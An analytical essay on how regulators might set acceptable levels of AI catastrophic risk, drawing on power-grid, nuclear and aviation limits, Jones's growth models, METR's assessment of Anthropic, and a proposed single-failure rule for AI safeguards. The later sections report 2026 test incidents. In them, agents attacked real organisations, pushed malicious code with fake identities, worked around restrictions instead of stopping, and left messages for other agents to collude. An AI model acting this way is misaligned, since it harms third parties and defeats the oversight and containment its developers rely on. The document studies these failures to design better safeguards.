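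Cost-benefit analysis also adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. A large benefit to an AI company's customers could outweigh a risk of death to people who never agreed to it. On the grid, the customers at risk are broadly the same people who pay for reserves and benefit from cheaper power. Koessler and colleagues list the consent of the people affected as a separate way to decide whether a risk is acceptable. They add that a numerical limit can protect particular groups. US oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits where they put schools, hospitals or prisons at risk.

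Future generations can't consent either. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that democratic governments can't base policy on the interests of future people, because doing so implies reducing the risk of extinction even at extreme cost to people alive today. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

### Jones's models of growth and extinction

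Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has built two models for risks too large for the simple formula. In the version of the earlier model set out by Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but brings a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. Society decides how long to run it. Jones shows that society should continue only while:

yearly extinction risk × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth

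Jones values a year of life for the average American at about $250,000, or six times what that person consumes in a year. Society should therefore start only if the risk is below 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7 percent a year. As people get richer, they value their lives more, so the acceptable risk falls and society should eventually stop.

How soon they should stop depends on how much they enjoy extra wealth. Under "log utility", each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If people are more risk averse than this, their well-being approaches a ceiling as they get richer.

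| Yearly extinction risk | Risk aversion | Years of running AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 1% | 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 1% | 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |
| 2% | 1, 2 or 3 | 0 | None | 0% |

In Jones's model with log utility, society should accept a one-in-three total chance of extinction if the risk from AI is 1 percent a year, but stop running AI at once if it is 2 percent. At 1.5 percent, society should run AI for about seven years and accept a total risk of about 10 percent. Jones calls the yearly risks "completely made up" and offers the model as a way to understand the tradeoff. No current method of estimating AI risk could distinguish 1 percent a year from 2 percent, so a regulator couldn't use the model to set a limit.

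The population and the weight given to the future both cancel out of the formula, because a larger future increases both the potential gains from growth and the potential losses. Jones finds that people could reasonably accept much larger risks if AI also cured diseases and lengthened their lives, because they would be trading a chance of death from AI for a lower chance of death from other causes. But in Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma*, society can pause AI to work on safety or grow without it, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

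People would also disagree about whether to take the gamble. Extra consumption benefits poorer people more, so Jones expects them to be more willing to take the risk and richer or more cautious people to be less willing. An answer calculated for the average American could be wrong for most of the world, even though everyone would face the same extinction risk.

In the 2025 model, Jones assumes that AI development will go ahead and asks how much to spend on making it safer. His baseline is a single 1 percent chance of extinction, ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of output, or about $13,000 per American, every year for the decade. That would reduce the risk to 0.67 percent.

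Changing one assumption at a time gives:

- 8.3 percent of output if the initial risk is 0.5 percent
- 7.2 percent if a year's output removes only a fifth of the removable risk
- 5.9 percent if only a fifth of the risk is removable at all
- 29.5 percent if society also counts one future generation as large as the present one

Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the main inputs at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of output, with no value placed on future generations. But in a third of the simulations the best policy was to spend nothing, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* calls the paper "admirably bold" but points to huge uncertainty about its inputs.

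The results are better evidence that societies should spend more on AI safety than that any particular risk is acceptable. The 0.67 percent risk that remains in the baseline is what society can't cheaply remove once it has decided to go ahead, and it doesn't show that the decision was a good one.

### Limits from nuclear power and aviation

Regulators in other industries use much lower numbers. European guidance on aircraft design, AMC 25.1309, explains how regulators arrived at the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Aircraft had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse than that. They then assumed, "arbitrarily", that an aircraft has about 100 possible faults that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share:

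(1 in a million × 0.1) ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion

British officials set the nuclear limits by comparing nuclear risk with other risks. In *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*, the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, judged that workers in dangerous jobs would ordinarily accept an annual risk of death of at most about 1 in 1,000. It set the limit for the public ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000, and considered risks below 1 in a million broadly acceptable.

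The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also used everyday dangers as its starting point for setting acceptable risk. Under its 1986 safety goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident. Accidents then killed about 1 in 2,000 Americans a year, so the added risk should be no more than about 1 in 2 million a year.

Like the grid's one-in-ten reliability target, these limits rest partly on judgment, but the regulators also had accident statistics to start from. An AI regulator has no such statistics for catastrophes.

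Copying the numbers also runs into a problem of scale. A nuclear limit protects individuals who live near one plant. If the danger is extinction, everyone on Earth faces the same risk at once:

| Limit or estimate | Yearly risk to each person | Average deaths a year among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear safety goal | 1 in 2 million | 4,000 |
| UK nuclear, broadly acceptable | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
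| UK nuclear, unacceptable | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| Jones's baseline after optimal spending | 1 in 1,500 | 5.4 million |
| Jones's baseline | 1 in 1,000 | 8 million |

Jones's risks cover ten years, so the table divides them by ten to get annual figures. Even after society spends nearly a sixth of its output on safety, the risk in Jones's model is almost seven times the level that British regulators call unacceptable. If the initial risk were at the British limit, which is 0.1 percent over ten years, the best choice in his model would be to spend nothing, because the safety measures are too expensive to be worth buying at that level of risk.

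Some regulators set stricter limits for accidents that kill many people at once. Koessler and colleagues describe how they do this with F/N diagrams, which plot the number of deaths against how often accidents that large may happen. In 2001, the Health and Safety Executive suggested that an accident killing 50 or more people should happen no more than once in 5,000 years. If the permitted frequency kept falling in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for human extinction would be once in 800 billion years. The Executive never intended its figure to be used for extinction, and no developer could show that it met such a limit.

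The aviation figure has a different problem because it is a rate per hour of flight. If people used an AI model for a billion hours a day, a limit of one catastrophe per billion hours would allow one a day. An AI catastrophe might also kill millions of people, while a plane crash kills at most a few hundred.

Koessler and colleagues borrow methods from these industries but don't recommend that AI regulators copy their numbers. One method combines a fixed limit on risk with cost-benefit analysis. An activity that exceeds the limit can't go ahead, and an operator below it must keep reducing the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means until the cost of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This principle would suit a technology whose safeguards are hard to price better than a rule that lets developers stop as soon as costs slightly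 exceed benefits, though critics say it is vague and can encourage excessive caution or hold back innovation.

A strict limit could amount to a ban. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, published by Grace and colleagues in 2024, in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Even if that 5 percent were spread over a century, the yearly risk would be about 1 in 2,000, five times the British limit. A developer who thought the true risk was one in a million would pass easily. Because estimates differ this much, whether a developer passes could depend more on who estimates the risk than on where the limit is set.

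### Waiting for experts to agree

Watchorn published no derivation for the standard of one day in ten years, but utilities adopted it anyway. It lasted because the shortages that followed were tolerable. If they hadn't been, planners could have tightened the standard.

Some utilities may have calculated the risk on their existing system and adopted it as their target. If AI researchers did the same, they would treat the survey's 5 percent extinction risk as acceptable. The method only works if the present risk is tolerable, which is disputed for AI.

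Expert judgment about AI can also go out of date quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI), recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR later estimated a factor of about 2 for Anthropic.

Trial and error could still work for frequent harms such as ransomware. A regulator could set a provisional limit and tighten it if the public found the losses intolerable. But for a catastrophe that might happen once in a thousand years, the regulator would probably get no warning that a limit was ten times too loose.

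Regulators could also ask the public what risks it accepts. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Chauncey Starr tried to infer this from behavior by comparing accident statistics with the benefits of various activities. He concluded that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those imposed on them. The British nuclear limit for workers is only ten times the limit for the public.

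But people may tolerate a risk they don't find acceptable. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people in Oregon about 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, surgery and swimming. Participants thought many of these were too risky as they stood. A regulator who took the absence of complaints as approval, as utilities did with one-in-ten, might therefore set too loose a limit on AI risk. Neither study covered AI, and 76 people in one state can't represent everyone a frontier model could harm.

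Jones also uses the COVID-19 pandemic as a guide. The United States lost nearly 4 percent of a year's output as people cut back on economic activity to avoid a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. That suggests people will give up a lot to avoid a danger they can see. Jones warns that there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount, and voters may be less willing to pay to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened.

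### Who has the authority to decide

Developers now choose most limits on AI risk. They know the most about their models, but they receive much of the profit from a release while the public bears much of the risk. Jones expects this to produce an inefficient result without government intervention and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to experiment with risk thresholds but consider regulators "the most legitimate actors to define" them.

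The European Commission has the strongest powers so far. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale in the EU, The Next Web reported that month. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can use these powers to enforce obligations, but the AI Act doesn't set a maximum level of risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that the act calls for risk management that considers both the severity and the probability of harm, which could give the Commission a basis for asking for numbers. But under the Code of Practice, each developer still defines its own risk tiers.

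The United States has no equivalent law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. They differ in what else they would do:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.
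- Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

A regulator with the power to block a model has to decide how much risk is acceptable, even if it never states that level as a probability. In Order 747, FERC could call one-in-ten reasonable partly because it was already common practice, but an AI regulator would have no accepted number to approve. If it adopted the developers' own limits, it would give legal force to choices the public had little part in making.

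It could instead hold public consultations. Koessler and colleagues cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's work on its safety goals as an example. A national consultation would still leave out most of the people at risk, since a model released in California could contribute to a pandemic anywhere.

### What METR could check at Anthropic

Whoever chooses the limit also needs to know whether a developer has crossed it. METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 shows how far an outsider can now check this and how much that check depends on the company's cooperation.

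Early in the year, METR mostly had to judge what Anthropic had written. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report on the risks of automated research and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used its models, but METR thought the sample size and question wording made the results weak evidence about risk. The report also relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic hadn't published, and METR didn't examine whether the company was right to leave it out.

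METR had much more access for the assessment it published in November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to 2.5 full-time employees spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, finishing on October 29. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staffing, AI use and test scores. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

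*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the data included scores for unreleased models, although METR neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions.

The access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The sentence omitted from the public version was one of the most useful in the report, because a doubling was Anthropic's own threshold. METR suggested that describing the speedup as roughly twofold would have told readers more.

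METR's own estimate of about two was uncertain: not everyone on the team agreed with it, and METR said that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have been a surprise. In the main analysis of benchmark scores, the increase was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. That range accounts for uncertainty in each model's score, but not for METR's choice of models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current speedup.

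Readers can't fully check these judgments, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether a finding depended significantly on it. METR listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the removed information. Brinsa reports that METR told readers they would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

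Anthropic has a real reason to keep some details secret. It says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of the redacted information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But if the redacted details would help competitors develop AI faster, publishing them could increase the risk METR was assessing.

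Before METR published the assessment, Anthropic and other companies had pledged in a White House accord to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Anthropic can still require some redactions, the article reports, so outsiders can't repeat any analysis that depends on the redacted data.

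METR, like NERC on resource adequacy, can issue warnings but not orders. It can report that Anthropic may have crossed a threshold, but it can't choose the threshold or stop the company from training a model. It also called the catastrophic risk from the company's July models low, but gave no number to compare with a limit.

Congress could obtain the evidence without making it public. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full assessment. Government evaluators working inside the companies, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, could see such evidence routinely, but they would still need someone to tell them how much risk to allow.

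## Whether a single-failure rule would suit AI safeguards

Governments could put evaluators inside AI companies before deciding how much risk to allow, if they gave the evaluators a rule like the grid's N-1 rule to check against. An AI version might require that no single failed safeguard, wrong setting or human error, however unlikely, can lead to severe harm.

### What the rule would require

A developer would have to:

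1. List the safeguards that stand between the model and each kind of severe harm.
2. List the credible ways each safeguard could fail, including mistakes by staff.
3. Test every failure on the list by switching off the safeguard and checking that the others still prevent the harm.
4. After a real failure, restore the margin before continuing.

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that finds security flaws in software, and three safeguards are meant to prevent an attack on a hospital's computers. Account checks let only confirmed security firms use the agent. A misuse filter, run as a separate program, reads each request and action and blocks attacks on systems the customer doesn't own. Network limits let the agent connect only to addresses the customer has proved it controls.

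| Single failure | Safeguards left | Pass? |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal steals a customer's password | Filter, network limits | Yes |
| A software update breaks the filter | Account checks, network limits | Yes |
| An employee sets the network limits too loosely | Account checks, filter | Yes |
| A criminal steals the password of a "trusted" customer, for whom staff have switched off the filter and network limits | None | No |

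The developer seems to have three safeguards, but for trusted customers they all depend on one password. Keeping the network limits on for everyone would fix this.

Account checks do not help if the agent attacks the hospital without anyone asking it to. The developer then has only the filter, the network limits and whatever restraint the model learned in training. The developer therefore needs a separate list of safeguards for each route to harm.

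If the filter breaks, the system can still withstand one more failure. If staff then discover that the network limits are also too loose, only the account checks are left, with no margin for another failure. The developer would then have a fixed time to repair one of the two failed safeguards, as grid operators have 30 minutes, or would have to switch the agent off. Complying should be easier for a developer than for a grid operator, who has to keep supplying power in the meantime.

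### The single-failure criterion in nuclear power

Nuclear regulators already use a single-failure rule, which Basic and Vrbanic (2015) reviewed for Canada's regulator in *Assessing Regulatory Requirements and Guidelines for the Single Failure Criterion*. A safety system has to do its job despite any single failure and any further failures that the first one causes. The rule still relies partly on probability. Designers can leave out the failure of a passive component, such as a pipe, if they can show that it is very unlikely. A standard for nuclear safety systems, as amended by IEEE's *Correction Sheet* (1995), also lets engineers use a probabilistic assessment to exclude failures that aren't credible.

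The criterion also affects repairs. If a plant has two pumps and needs one, taking one out of service leaves no spare. The international guidance that Basic and Vrbanic describe allows this only for a short time. If operators can't restore the pump by the deadline, they must shut the reactor down or put it in another safe state. Some countries require enough equipment to cover a repair and a failure at once, such as three full-size pumps or four half-size ones.

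The single-failure rule has a mixed record in nuclear power. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2005), in *Draft Commission Paper on "Risk-Informed Alternatives to the Single Failure Criterion"*, told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that searching for the worst single failure had generally produced robust designs. But the criterion had not always made safety systems reliable enough, because of common-cause failures, multiple independent failures and repeated human errors. The NRC had added separate rules for some of these, such as those for a plant losing all its alternating-current power. The committee also reported that the value of redundancy varied about a hundredfold between systems. Removing it greatly increased the risk of core damage in some cases and barely changed it in others.

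At Fukushima in 2011, the tsunami was a common cause of failure that overwhelmed this kind of protection, according to an article in Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine. The article also warns against applying the criterion to every activity at a plant, because that would be very expensive and the added complexity could create new and unpredictable ways to fail.

US regulators have since moved toward calculated risk. The law firm Perkins Coie describes a new licensing rule for reactors, Part 53, as a departure from standard assumptions such as a single failure. Applicants now have to use probabilistic risk assessment, other systematic methods, or both. Yet Part 53 keeps a version of the single-failure idea. Its *Definitions* in the Code of Federal Regulations call for at least two independent layers of defense, so that no single layer, however robust, is "exclusively relied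 upon". The Breakthrough Institute's critique of the rule, *Part 53*, attributes such restrictions to legacy assumptions about reactor design.

That criticism is weaker for AI, because the layers are meant to compensate for uncertainty and AI developers face far more uncertainty than reactor engineers do.

### What developers say about layers

Developers already endorse layered safeguards, usually calling them "defense in depth", a term from the nuclear industry. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) notes that OpenAI lists it as a core principle and that Google DeepMind cites it in its plans against misuse. But a developer can have five safeguards and still depend on one of them, as with the trusted accounts in the example.

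Some developers also publish something close to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) argued that its summer 2025 models did not pose a significant risk of sabotage, meaning actions by a model that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report did not cover harm that people cause deliberately. An evaluator could apply the single-failure test to such an argument by assuming that one claim at a time is false and checking whether the conclusion still holds. An argument that depends entirely on the claim that the model has no harmful goals would fail the test, even if that claim is probably true.

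### Would the rule have caught the 2026 incidents?

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. To measure the most the models could do, it gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting harm.

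Before the first run, AISI had given up two of the three safeguards in the earlier example, and account checks were irrelevant. The isolated test environment protected AISI's own systems but not the rest of the internet, so the only remaining safeguard was the model's restraint. A reviewer who assumed that restraint would fail would have found nothing designed to stop an attack in progress. The behavior began on July 25, and AISI's general security monitoring flagged it on July 28. AISI then ended every run within an hour.

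So the test would have failed a single-failure review on paper if the reviewer had counted misbehavior by the model as a credible failure. AISI had not expected agents to target real people. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough. Ontario Hydro made a similar mistake before the 1965 blackout by keeping a relay setting that had been safe at lower power flows. Anyone applying a single-failure rule to AI would therefore need to keep updating the list of credible failures.

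The model's restraint also failed too often to be treated like a component that fails once in a century. Nine of the 10 runs in which it failed came from 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, a rate of about one in five, and the other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The conditions were unusual, and most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, so this isn't a failure rate for ordinary use.

Anthropic had a similar problem in its own testing, but its models had internet access by mistake. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the environment connected. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* adds that the usual cyber safeguards were off and that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access. One wrong setting was therefore enough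 to let the models reach real systems, which a single-failure rule would forbid.

The models might not have held back even if they had known the targets were real. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make this clearer, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm.

In October, Anthropic reported further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. A restriction with no second safeguard behind it would fail a single-failure test. But Anthropic called the impact minimal, so a rule about severe harm might not have applied. Reviewers would have to consider the worst harm the same failure could cause as well as the harm it did cause.

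Both organizations have since added layers of protection. AISI is introducing tighter network controls and live monitoring, and now says containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. These steps also meet the duty to stop until someone has restored the margin.

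### When safeguards fail together

Counting safety layers can greatly overstate protection if the layers fail for the same reason. Dung and Mai imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together one time in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together one time in ten, so nine of the techniques add nothing.

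Even a small chance of a shared failure can account for most of the risk. Suppose three safeguards each fail 1 percent of the time, and any one of them is enough to prevent harm. If they fail independently, all three fail together one time in a million. If there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance that a single cause disables all of them, the risk is about a thousand times higher. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would hardly reduce it, just as extra power plants do little good if they freeze with the rest. The safeguards would pass a test that removes one at a time whether or not they shared this weakness.

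To see how much AI techniques overlap, Dung and Mai compared seven methods of training or designing a model to behave safely against seven conditions that might defeat them. Four of the methods show the pattern:

- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer.
- **AI feedback:** another AI does the rating, guided by written principles.
- **Debate:** two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.
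- **Representation engineering:** researchers find the internal activity linked to a concept such as honesty, and adjust it.

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't pay the method's cost | Holds | Holds | Unclear | Holds |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| The model learns early to fake good behavior | May fail | May fail | Holds | May fail |
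| AI systems collude | Holds | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| Training on one narrow bad task causes wider bad behavior | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| Judging work is no easier than doing it | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| Good behavior in training doesn't carry over | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail |

Every condition that threatens human feedback also threatens AI feedback, so using both adds less protection than it seems to. Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness. Dung and Mai think that combination deserves much more research, though it is still unclear whether debate works in practice. They also argue that researchers should often prefer a less reliable method that fails in different conditions. If an existing safeguard fails 1 percent of the time, adding one that independently fails 10 percent of the time cuts the risk of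 both failing to 0.1 percent, while adding one that fails only 1 percent of the time, but always along with the first, leaves that risk at 1 percent.

The table records judgments rather than measurements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It also doesn't cover monitoring and other controls on a finished model. Limits on network access probably have different weaknesses from training methods, since a model that has fooled its human raters still can't use a connection it doesn't have. A misuse filter built from a similar AI model may share more of the training methods' weaknesses.

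Shared causes also appeared in the 2026 incidents. All four of Anthropic's cases came from evaluations built by the same partner. The 122 runs in AISI's test were supposed to be separate, but one agent left public messages offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

A single-failure rule can cover only the shared causes that someone has thought of. Grid planners already treat the loss of two circuits on the same towers as one event. An AI developer could likewise count it as one failure when a contractor's error, or an employee who controls every setting, disables several safeguards. The grid's N-1 rule also misses unlisted causes, such as hidden faults that turn one failure into a cascade.

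### How far a test can replace a risk estimate

A developer could apply a single-failure rule now, even though estimates of AI risk still vary by factors of a hundred or more. An evaluator needs access to the safeguard settings and a list of failures to test, and anyone with the same access can repeat a disputed test. The rule would also have given people reason to ask, before the AISI and Anthropic tests began, whether the safeguards would still work if any one of them failed.

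A single-failure rule would still require evaluators to choose an acceptable risk, because AI safeguards don't pass or fail as cleanly as power lines. A line rated for 100 MW can be expected to carry 100 MW each time, but a filter that stops 99 percent of attempts may still let one through if an attacker keeps trying. Evaluators therefore have to decide how skilled the testers should be, how long they should try and how often they may succeed. Those choices set a tolerated level of risk, though nobody has to estimate how many attackers there are or how much damage they would do.

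An attacker who gets past the account checks will also start on the filter immediately, without waiting for the developer to restore the margin. Planning for one failure may therefore not be enough when the possible harm is catastrophic. In the US rules for rocket launches, the 2019 text of the Code of Federal Regulations' *System hazard controls* generally required systems that could endanger the public to tolerate one fault, and those that could cause a catastrophe to tolerate two.

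Theft of the model would be harder to plan for. Account checks, filters and network limits don't apply to a copy running on a thief's computers, and the developer can't restore them. Under a strict single-failure rule, a developer would need several independent barriers around a dangerous model's files. The developer also couldn't publish those files unless something outside its control, such as the difficulty of obtaining materials for a weapon, would reliably prevent the harm.
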